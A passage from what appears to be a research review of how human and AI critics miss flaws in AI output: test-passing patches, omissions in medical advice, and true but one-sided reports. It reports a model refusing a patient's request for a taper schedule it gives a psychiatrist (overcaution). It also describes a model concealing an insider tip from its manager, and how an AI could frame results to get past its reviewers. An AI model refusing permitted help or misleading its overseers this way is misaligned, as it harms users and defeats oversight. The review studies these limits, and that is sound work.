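In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the weaker critic is a set of automated tests and the stronger one is a person who knows the project. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, took 296 AI-written patches for three open-source projects. The patches came from a benchmark that asks models to fix real software problems and uses tests to decide whether they succeeded. Four of the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed the patches much as they normally would.

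METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a second reviewer's objection doesn't necessarily mean that the first reviewer missed a serious flaw. After adjusting for this acceptance rate, METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

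Some rejections concerned only style or project conventions, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. The Decoder, reporting on the study, stresses how many were for basic functional errors. Another of METR's measures suggests that the flaws were often more than cosmetic. The share of patches that passed the tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would accept, and 24 points higher than the share they considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Roughly two-thirds of the 35-point gap therefore came from patches that maintainers considered less than 80% of the way there.

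The flaws that tests missed did not become steadily milder as models improved. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but more of the passing patches failed to do their main job. From 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that patches that would once have failed the tests now passed, with poor code quality as their only flaw.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, had milder results. It checked an AI agent's work on 18 tasks for missing tests, poor documentation and formatting problems as well as functional errors. The code often worked, and METR attributes much of the difficulty of using it to inadequate tests, formatting and general quality. These results aren't directly comparable with the later study's, because a typical human solution changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

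The later study gives an upper estimate of the harm in one respect, because the AI systems had no chance to revise their patches in response to the objections, whereas a human developer usually does. METR expects better instructions could also prevent many of the quality problems.

### Which missed flaws get counted

Re-examination counts only the flaws the stronger critic finds, and these may not be typical of all the flaws earlier reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers have left 100 serious flaws and 900 minor ones in a program. A stronger critic that catches 60% of the serious flaws and 20% of the minor ones will report 60 serious and 180 minor flaws. A quarter of the flaws it reports are serious, compared with a tenth of all the missed flaws. If the rates are reversed, it will report 20 serious and 540 minor flaws, and fewer than 4% of the flaws it reports will be serious.

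The Firefox audits probably found a disproportionate share of serious flaws, because the auditors were looking for them. A member of the Anthropic team told Axios that they had set out to learn whether Claude could find undiscovered high-severity bugs. In the first experiments with its own system, Mozilla asked for ways out of the sandbox, and people helped choose which parts of the code to search. Audits aimed at security flaws may leave minor problems, such as a misaligned button, unreported.

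Publicity adds to this bias. A company that makes a model has a reason to announce the serious flaws it finds, and may never announce a scan that finds nothing. Stenberg's results are valuable partly because he maintains the code, has no model to promote, and published the counts even though they were unimpressive. Bianchi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing papers at random, and serious mistakes made up a much smaller share of their findings than of the findings in Firefox.

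The other bias comes from flaws that the stronger critic also misses. Bianchi and colleagues tested their checker on 90 mistakes they had inserted into five of their own papers, and it caught 60%. The checker finds 3.9 mistakes in the average published paper. If it catches the same share of natural mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5 of the kinds it looks for. The severity of the 2.6 it misses is unknown.

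Mythos searched Firefox soon after Opus 4.6 had, so its results give a rare look at some of the flaws that a strong critic missed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Bobby Holley of Mozilla welcomed the results as a sign that defenders could at last find all the bugs. He also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws Mythos did, which suggests that people had missed them for lack of time rather than ability. In a later, more cautious account, Mozilla says that undiscovered bugs remain.

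The Opus 4.6 search found 14 high-severity vulnerabilities, and the later Mythos search found another 180. High-severity flaws made up 64% of the vulnerabilities in the Opus search and 66% in the Mythos search, whereas their share should have fallen if strong critics missed mostly mild flaws. Both searches concentrated on security and the second was much more extensive, so this is only one suggestive comparison, but it gives no sign that the flaws Opus 4.6 missed were milder than the ones it caught.

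## Whether serious harm comes from what is left out

Omissions could cause most of the harm that remains after review, either because they are more harmful than other flaws or because critics miss them more often. In medicine, where doctors can say what a good answer should have contained, omissions account for most of the serious errors. This seems to be mainly because omissions are so common, since a typical omission may well be milder than a typical false statement. The evidence is clearer on how often critics miss them. Language models miss omissions far more often than false statements when simply asked whether anything is wrong.

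### How much of the harm omissions cause

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of medical advice in *First, do NOHARM* and have since enlarged it. They rewrote 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, to protect the patients, and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice. AI systems then recommended what to do in each case.

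To score the answers, Wu and colleagues listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A system should recommend any action rated 7 or more and avoid any rated 3 or less. It makes a severe error if it leaves out an action that all three doctors rated 9 or recommends one that all three rated 1. A language model matched the answers to the listed actions, and it agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

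Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors by number. The scale weights severe omissions and severe commissions equally, so the benchmark can't show that one is worse than the other.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the other 63% contained no action whose omission all three doctors considered severely harmful. If about four-fifths of the worst system's severe cases involved an omission, that system left out a crucial action in roughly half of the cases that needed one.

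Some of these omissions are less alarming than their label. The grading was strict, so an action that an answer implied but didn't state often counted as missing. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question might not expect the answer to cover. Wu and colleagues accept that the harm would occur only if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete. On the other hand, the list of actions began as suggestions from eight language models, which doctors then condensed and checked. If none of the eight suggested a necessary action, it may never have reached the list, and no system would have lost points for leaving it out.

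Sometimes a model leaves out information that it could have given. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios written to bring caution into conflict with good care. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) for three years and has ten days' supply left. The next appointment with a psychiatrist is six weeks away, and the patient's GP won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for tapering off. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it provided a schedule all five times.

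Gringras scored omissions from 0 to 4 and commissions from 0 to 3. Opus averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for commissions, and the other five models also scored higher for omissions than for commissions. The two scales aren't directly comparable. Gringras also kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models, so the averages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, testing only for harmful statements can produce a misleading ranking. GPT-5.2, for example, had the lowest commission score, 0.09, but the second-highest omission score, 1.13, partly because some of its answers were blank.

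The omission scores also depend heavily on the judge. Opus scored the answers (including its own) using a checklist of critical actions, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them using a simpler rubric. Opus found some omission harm in 551 of the answers that both judges scored, and Gemini found none in 477 of those. Two doctors who used Gemini's rubric on other answers agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other.

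Gringras blames the rubric, which limits the omission score to 1 if an answer offers at least one concrete way forward. A refusal that mentions the emergency department therefore does well. This is plausible, but the doctors' scores also fit the simpler explanation that many of the omissions weren't very harmful. Even the taper schedule is debatable, because according to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe taper and the schedule is an emergency measure. The data can't show which explanation is right, since only seven of the 100 answers the doctors scored also have a score from Opus.

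A study of clinical notes gives reason to doubt that the average omission is more serious than the average unsupported statement. Asgari and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) had clinicians check notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 191 hallucinations (statements that the transcript didn't support), 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 of 1,712 omissions (17%).

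A hallucination was therefore more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. But there were nine times as many omissions, so they made up 77% of the 370 major errors. This is close to the share in NOHARM, although the two studies define serious errors differently. Omissions were also the most common error in three human audits of AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. They made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in those audits.

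### How often critics miss omissions

Language models have trouble finding missing text even when they can compare a document with the original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what had changed. A simple program that compares the two files line by line would find every deletion. The models scored between 86% and 99.5% at spotting inserted text, depending on the type of document, but their scores for deleted text were 57% lower on average.

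A critic rarely has a perfect original to compare against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested critics that score AI scribes' notes and see only the transcript and the note. The researchers wrote notes, checked them against the transcript, then either removed one fact (293 notes) or added or altered one (202 notes). They measured how often a critic scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

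The study tested eight versions of the critic, which differed in their instructions, in whether they gave a verdict or a score, and in how many times they answered. The versions ranked the pair correctly 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50–63% of the time when one had been left out. They did no better at catching omissions when given a single note, as they would be in practice. The two versions that reported the most omissions flagged 40–42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

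Serious omissions were only slightly easier to detect. The best version ranked 68% of pairs correctly when the missing fact was critical, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and 57% when it was peripheral. Letting one critic reason more raised its result for omissions from 57% to 67%, but its results for added and altered facts also improved, so the gap between the two kinds of flaw didn't close.

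Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. *AbsenceBench* supports this, because models did much better when a marker showed each place where text had been deleted. A real critic can't use this remedy, because placing the markers would require already knowing what was missing.

The same weakness appears outside medicine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to review answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. The models reported a planted wrong answer six to seven times as often as a deliberately omitted acceptable one. Detection exceeded the false-alarm rate on correct keys by 30 percentage points for wrong answers and by 9 for omissions, and the 9 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the tests did not let the models reason before answering.

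A study of engineering requirements seems to contradict this. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' reviews of 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station with the judgment of three human evaluators. Claude Opus 4.7 typically caught a third of the flaws, and GPT-5, the best of the ten, caught 47%. Opus missed incomplete requirements about half the time, no more often than ambiguous ones. It missed 89% of incorrect requirements and never noticed an unnecessary one.

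These results are weaker than they look, because the published rates imply that the set contained only two incomplete requirements and one unnecessary one. The study also examined each requirement separately, so it did not test for missing requirements. A requirement that the arm move "quickly" is incomplete, but a critic can see the vague word and ask how quickly. If nobody wrote a requirement for a power failure, a critic has no text to question.

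The critic that Saunders and colleagues trained wrote mostly about coverage. This is weak evidence that omissions are easy to find, because every summary leaves something out, which makes it easy to write a true comment about coverage. It is much harder to tell whether a particular important fact is missing.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and material were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that human and machine critics could usefully divide the work.

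### What peer review removed and what it left

If omissions are more numerous and harder to catch, review should reduce the total harm while increasing the share that comes from omissions. For example, if a critic caught 80% of the major hallucinations and 40% of the major omissions among the 370 major errors that Asgari and colleagues found, about 17 hallucinations and 172 omissions would remain. The number of major errors would fall by almost half, but the share that are omissions would rise from 77% to 91%.

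Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, found a pattern of this kind. They gave 12 models 100 descriptions of patients with eye problems and asked for a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps for each patient. They also grouped the models into three councils of four. Each member answered alone, then reviewed and ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written which. One model, the chair, used the answers and reviews to write a final answer. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in any of the councils, compared every answer with one that experts had approved.

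When the leading companies' flagship models answered individually, 22.5% of their answers were potentially harmful, compared with 10.0% when they answered as a council. A council of faster models and a council of open-source models also reduced harm. Across all three councils, 60.4% of the harmful answers were harmful only because of an omission, compared with 44.5% of those from single models.

That comparison leaves out answers that contained both a harmful omission and a harmful commission. These were 20.8% of the councils' harmful answers and 32.9% of the single models'. When they are included, 81% of the councils' harmful answers and 77% of the single models' contained a harmful omission, a much smaller difference. The published percentages also let readers calculate how often each kind of harm occurred among all answers.

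| Answers containing | Single models (1,200 answers) | Councils (300 answers) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 30.9% | 16.0% | 48% |
| A harmful omission | 23.9% | 13.0% | 46% |
| A harmful commission | 17.2% | 6.3% | 63% |
| Mild harm at worst | 6.8% | 4.7% | 32% |
| Moderate harm at worst | 19.4% | 9.3% | 52% |
| Severe harm | 4.7% | 2.0% | 57% |

The last three rows support the optimistic view. Review removed more of the severe harm than of the mild harm, and the councils' remaining harmful answers were severe slightly less often (12.5% against 15.1%). Other results support the pessimistic view. Review removed harmful omissions less effectively than harmful commissions, and omissions were involved in four-fifths of the remaining harm. One council answer in fifty could still have led to a patient losing their sight or dying.

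The severity figures are weak evidence for either side. Only six council answers were severe, and the difference in severity was not statistically significant. A second AI judge agreed with the first only moderately about whether an answer was harmful, and less well about how harmful it was. With the weights that Wu and colleagues use for mild, moderate and severe harm (1, 8 and 24), the councils left about 46% of the harm per answer. So the missed flaws may have been milder on average, but a large share of the harm remained.

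The format may have caused some of the omissions, because answers were limited to five steps. The review process may have caused others, since Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council drops a correct point when only one member has raised it. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation. Working alone, it gave a complete plan for 85% of the patients, while the council it belonged to did so for 75%. The council gave a harmful answer in eight cases where GPT-5.2 alone had given a safe one, and the reverse happened once.

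Chen and colleagues describe a similar effect in answer keys. If reviewers mostly notice wrong entries and delete them, each round of review shortens the key without filling its gaps. But this isn't inevitable. In NOHARM, omissions made up a smaller share of the better systems' severe errors. Wu and colleagues also found that models could improve one another's advice if a strong model did the final review, and that reviewing answers from another company's model worked better than having models review their own.

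People can also leave out things that an AI system has told them. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write treatment plans, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors often left out appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the assistant's own.

### Whether a checklist makes omissions visible

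The obvious reply to the pessimist is to give the critic a list of what the work should contain, instead of asking whether anything is missing. The critic can then check the text for each item, such as whether the note mentions the penicillin allergy. William Saunders's proposal for the fusion generator, in which a critic looks for ways the design could hurt people, works in much the same way.

Fox and colleagues tested this reply in two forms. In the first, a model that sees only the transcript lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. Another step removes the weak ones and grades the rest by severity. The critic then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. In the second form, the critic lists the facts and then checks them in response to a single prompt, with more room to reason.

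| Method | Omissions caught | Critical omissions caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best critic without a checklist | 8.3% | not reported | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

Checklists clearly help, and they help most with critical omissions. The single prompt caught 89 of the 151 critical omissions (59%) but only 19 of the 142 others (13%). That gap of about 46 percentage points is much wider than the 5 to 20 points usual for code and scientific papers. Part of it arises because the other omitted facts were more likely to remain elsewhere in the note, which would make their removal harder to notice. The best method still missed about four in ten critical omissions.

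Most of the benefit came from making the critic answer separately for each item. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary critic the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63% of pairs correctly, up from 57%. When the critic gave a yes-or-no answer for each fact, it ranked 79% correctly. Omissions are hard to detect from an overall score because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes it. On average, complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

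Checklists have drawbacks as well. The method with separate steps was worse than an ordinary critic at noticing false statements, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove any fact on the list. Anyone using it would need a second critic to catch them. Both methods also failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, catching none and four, respectively, of 57 such cases. These omissions lose the least information, but they could still mislead a hurried doctor who looks only at the allergy section.

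Real notes were harder to judge than the constructed ones. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), their survey of three AI scribes already in use. With its original settings, the single prompt flagged 85% of the notes that had a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those with no confirmed flaw. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, those figures fell to 32% and 5%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the survey missed.

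In the same survey, a panel of models checked each suspected flaw before counting it. The panel confirmed 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions. A critic that reports many omissions will therefore give users many comments to dismiss. How important a missing fact must be before it counts is also partly a matter of opinion. Fox works for Composo, which runs AI critics of this kind, but Composo's own critic ranked only 52% of the omission pairs correctly in the comparison.

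All these results depend on a source that contains the missing facts. The allergy is in the transcript, so a model can put it on the list. In a test on consultations whose facts people had already written down, the listing step recovered 646 of the 650 facts. The request for a fusion generator doesn't mention bombs, so somebody has to think of that danger before it can go on a checklist. For work of this kind, the checklist may have omissions too.

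Models do not write such lists reliably. Chen and colleagues found them much better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the whole list. In 43,227 scored items from a system in use, answer keys written by models were about ten times as likely to go wrong by leaving out a correct answer as by including a wrong one. When a short rule defined what belonged, such as "words with a double letter", models could overcome the problem by writing the rule as a program or by reasoning for longer. No short rule defines "everything that could go wrong with this design".

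Leike and colleagues suggested having a second agent criticize the list. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives that agent the same task that models did so badly when reviewing answer keys. Developers may do better to add an item whenever an accident or an expert reveals a new danger, so that every later critic can check for it. This approach works for dangers that recur, but it offers no protection the first time one occurs.

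People also find it hard to notice what a list lacks. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs listed reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, and ended with a branch for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that each branch would account for, and those who saw the full tree gave the last one about 8%.

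Other people saw a tree without three of the branches, including the starting and ignition systems. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. Because people put too little under "all other problems", ending a checklist with "anything else?" is unlikely to make up for the items that nobody thought to include.

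## Whether true but one-sided presentation gets past critics

A checklist catches an omission when somebody has listed the missing fact. Selective framing can get past a checklist because the listed fact may be in the report, but where few people will read it. Suppose a group of eight hospitals tries out scheduling software and asks an AI system to summarize the trial for its board. On the first page, the system reports that waiting times fell by 30% at Northfield, 25% at Easton and 20% at Westbrook, and that managers at all three want to keep the software. An appendix gives the results for all eight hospitals. Waiting times rose by 20% at the other five, so the average change was an increase of about 3%.

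A critic that checks this summary sentence by sentence will compare each figure with the trial data and find that it matches. The summary would also meet a checklist requirement to report the results from every site. The text doesn't state the false claim that the software shortens waits; the board members infer it.

*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in conversations, separates selective withholding from fabrication and from evasion, which avoids the question. A lie detector won't necessarily catch selective withholding. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, detects statements that a model believes to be false and explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

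### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have an argument that one-sided reports shouldn't fool anybody. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as they like about it, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the exact number. Economists call this unraveling.

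Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport it, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". A hospital board with this attitude would have assumed the worst about any result missing from the first page. An AI system that wanted the board's approval would have gained nothing by moving five results to the appendix.

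The argument holds only if the reader knows which facts exist, knows that the sender has them and can take them all in. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few items. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, a board with time for three results would infer that the other five hospitals did no better than Westbrook, where waits fell by 20%. The board would be right, but it still would not know that waits at those five hospitals had risen.

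Disclosure also fails when the reader can't tell whether the sender has the facts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this uncertainty to explain why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would cost them nothing to release. In the apple example, suppose that any number from zero to 100 is equally likely and that 25 of every 100 sellers haven't counted. Buyers know this but can't tell which sellers haven't counted.

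1. The 25 sellers who haven't counted say nothing. Their boxes hold 50 apples on average.
2. Of the 75 who have counted, 25 have fewer than about 33 apples. They say nothing either, and their boxes average about 17.
3. Buyers therefore face 50 silent sellers whose boxes average about 33, and pay for 33 apples.
4. A seller with 40 apples does better by saying so, while a seller with 10 does better by staying silent and passing for someone who hasn't counted.

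If u is the share of sellers who haven't counted, the cutoff below which the others stay silent, as a fraction of a full box, is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

With u at 25%, the cutoff is a third. It falls slowly as u shrinks, so even if only 1% of sellers haven't counted, those with the emptiest 9% of boxes can still hide. Buyers are right on average, but they overestimate most when the news is worst. With u at 25%, they overestimate a box of 30 apples by about three and an empty box by about 33.

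Small disclosure costs do less to prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible unless paying to disclose their news would leave some senders worse off than revealing the worst possible news for free.

The remedy for Dye's problem is to let readers find out what the sender knows. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has information. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning to AI output and suggests that users ask for evidence and for records of where each piece of information came from.

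There is some evidence that language models respond to what the reader already knows. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model trades shares on an inside tip and must then report to a manager. When the manager didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points stronger in a Gemma model and 13 points stronger in a Qwen model. But the concealment was a false "No", so the result may not carry over to true but one-sided presentation.

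### How language models read selective reports

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested whether models read with the skepticism that the theory requires. One model, the sender, played a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. Another, the receiver, had to work out the facts from the sender's message and could check statements up to a limit. In one variant, the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact that the sender mentioned. The sender then largely stopped fabricating and began to leave out unfavorable facts instead. Even so, the receiver judged more accurately than when it could check nothing.

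The receivers inferred little from the facts that senders left out. In games with 24 facts, the senders omitted between 50% and 77% of them, weighted by importance. Kimi-K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing facts at almost exactly the values they would have expected before reading the message. In games with 12 facts, all five receivers marked the missing facts down slightly. It was partly reasonable not to mark them down more, because senders paid a small cost for every fact they stated and may have left some out to save money. But if a receiver treats omissions as neutral, the sender has no reason to report bad news.

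*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what models conclude from true statements chosen to mislead them. It used 1,090 rumors about six news events. For each rumor, the researchers showed models truthful fragments, none of which established it, and asked whether the fragments supported it. Twelve of the 14 models answered yes more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

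Extra review made little difference. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60–75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge that could read both the original posts and the five analyses accepted 58–70%. Copies that make the same inference don't correct one another, and their agreement can look like confirmation.

Hu and colleagues had more success with a critic that examined the conclusion. It checked whether each post would establish the claim or only make it more plausible, and flagged sets of posts that pushed a claim no single post established. It flagged 91% of the misleading sets and 4% of ordinary reports on the same events. When models used its assessment, the accuracy of their decisions rose by 5.6 to 29 points.

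A user who rejected every conclusion without direct support would lose many good ones along with the bad, because sound conclusions often rest on several facts together. Hu and colleagues also assembled posts in the same persuasive way around claims that were not rumors, and the critic found no direct support in 61% of those sets.

True statements mislead less often than false ones. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions that they could answer correctly unaided, and added a misleading passage. True passages that didn't apply to the question led the models to the intended wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% for false passages that did apply. But a fact-checker can remove only the false passages. If the two kinds were equally common, and a critic removed more than about 61% of the false passages and none of the true ones, the true passages would mislead more often.

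Recognizing that a message misleads is also easier than explaining how. In *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, models could often tell how readers would interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, particularly when that depended on omitted information or the message's original context. The models had little evidence beyond the claim and its immediate context, so a critic with access to sources might do better.

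### A rival who has the missing facts

Competition between interested parties can partly make up for readers' lack of skepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can reach the right decision when the parties supplying the facts have sufficiently opposed interests, because one side gains by revealing what the other gains by leaving out. A hospital board wouldn't need to be suspicious if a competing software company also had the trial data, because the competitor would present the five bad results.

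Debate between AI systems relies on a similar hope. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the premise that the correct side will generally have more and better arguments. The most relevant experiments hide a text from the judge and let the debaters quote it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts that debate in this setting can beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, because an opposing debater brings out evidence from the hidden text. The gains were smaller in later experiments on subjects such as mathematics and coding.

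Both debaters in these experiments had the text. If only the system that wrote the hospital summary has the trial data, an opponent can ask about the other five hospitals but can't say what happened there.

Holland and colleagues point out that even debaters who lead a judge to the right verdict can choose which true claims to present and how to order and frame them, and that an opponent has no reason to object.

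The judge may also be a weak point. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that protocols must account for human judges' biases. It suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they pick a winner, but does not test the idea.

### Reviewers that raise a concern and accept anyway

A critic can notice that something is wrong with a persuasive report and still approve it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented data and no experiments, using one or more of five ways to make a paper convincing. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed them. Jiang and colleagues set the stricter of two pass marks so that the reviewers would accept about 32% of real papers, the share a leading conference accepted. Real papers that reached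 the lower mark had at least an even chance of acceptance by humans.

| How the paper persuades | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, lower mark | At least one reviewer doubts its integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional results | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favorable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
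| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The study doesn't test framing alone, because the data were false. The tactic closest to selective framing, choosing comparisons that favor the paper's own method, worked least well. Reviewers accepted papers that used it about as often as real ones. That is alarming for papers with no experiments behind them, but it doesn't suggest that one-sided comparisons are especially persuasive. The study also had no fabricated papers written without these tactics, so it can't show how much each one raised the acceptance rate.

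The reviewers often gave passing scores to papers they had raised concerns about. The o3 model raised most of the concerns, and it passed between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the method. The other two models often did the same, but they raised too few concerns for their percentages to be reliable.

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The reviewers raised concerns about more of the papers (86%, up from 57%), but they also accepted more at the stricter threshold (44%, up from 28%). Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since half the papers were real. When used as a detector, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, while the other two models flagged none of the fabricated ones.

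A reviewer's doubts don't prevent harm if the paper still passes. Jiang and colleagues recommend passing a paper with an integrity concern only if a senior reviewer overrides the concern. The reviewer's doubts would then affect the decision, but with a false alarm rate like o3's, senior reviewers would have a lot to read.

### Whether framing hides the worst harm in particular

One-sided presentation could make every kind of flaw harder to detect, or it could hide the severe ones most. The best available data broken down by severity come from medicine, and they concern bad advice rather than true but one-sided presentation. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 published case records together with a clinician's reasoning. In the misleading version, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and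 proposed next steps that could harm the patient. Expert clinicians rated the potential harm of each step as mild, moderate, severe or fatal. Lopez and colleagues told the models to do their own analysis and recorded which harmful steps each model repeated in at least one of 20 runs.

Of the 21 models (counting different reasoning settings separately), 14 repeated harmful advice less often the more severe it was. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mild items, 48.5% of the moderate, 37.7% of the severe and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones. The 33-point gap between mild and potentially fatal items is wider than most of the gaps for code and scientific papers. GPT-4o's rate fell much less, from 89.8% of the mild items to 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones.

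These results support the optimistic view, with some reservations. Judging from the percentages, only 27 of the items were potentially fatal, so a single item changes a model's rate by almost four points. The rates also count steps that a model might have recommended without the clinician's influence. If models are more likely to suggest an unnecessary blood test than a dangerous drug anyway, some of the gap would appear even in models that ignored the clinician.

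Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a filter that kept a recommendation only if the model made it in more than half of the runs. For the second, they told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was inexperienced, unsure or both.

| Potential harm | Repeated, 21 models | After the majority filter | Repeated, three models | After new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
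| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 53.1% | 20.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
| Fatal | 32.1% | 5.3% | 29.6% | 23.5% |

The filter worked best on the most dangerous advice, which models tended to repeat only occasionally. It cut fatal items by 83.5% and mild ones by 62.7%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested. The prompts worked better on mild items, removing about three-fifths of them but only a fifth of the fatal ones, and afterwards the models repeated fatal advice slightly more often than mild advice. With GPT-5, one prompt raised the repetition rate for fatal items from 40.7% to 51.9%. A remedy can therefore reduce the number of errors while removing models' tendency to repeat mild advice more often than fatal advice. Together, the prompts and the filter left less than 3% of the items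 at every level of severity.

The original gap probably would not carry over to selective framing. A model can reject a dangerous treatment using prior information about the danger, and the worst dangers are probably the best known. The hospital summary contains no bad advice, so its readers would have to become suspicious of three true and welcome results.

The theory of disclosure also gives a reason to expect the opposite pattern. A sender who wants approval gains most by hiding the worst facts, and in the example with the apples, the buyers made their largest mistakes about the emptiest boxes. This holds only if the sender has a motive. An AI system that wrote a lopsided summary through carelessness might bury good and bad results alike, and so hide minor and severe problems about equally. Hu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and *MisleadQA* all measured how often models were misled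 but didn't sort the cases by severity, so their results can't show which pattern is more common.

Some severe facts are hard to hide because readers expect to see them. Anyone reviewing a drug trial will look for the number of deaths and, if it is missing, will assume the worst, as Grossman's buyer does with an unlabeled box. The same reviewer has no reason to look for a harm that no earlier trial has reported. If the report puts that harm in an appendix under a neutral heading, its severity won't make it easier to find.

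## What training against a critic does to the flaws that remain

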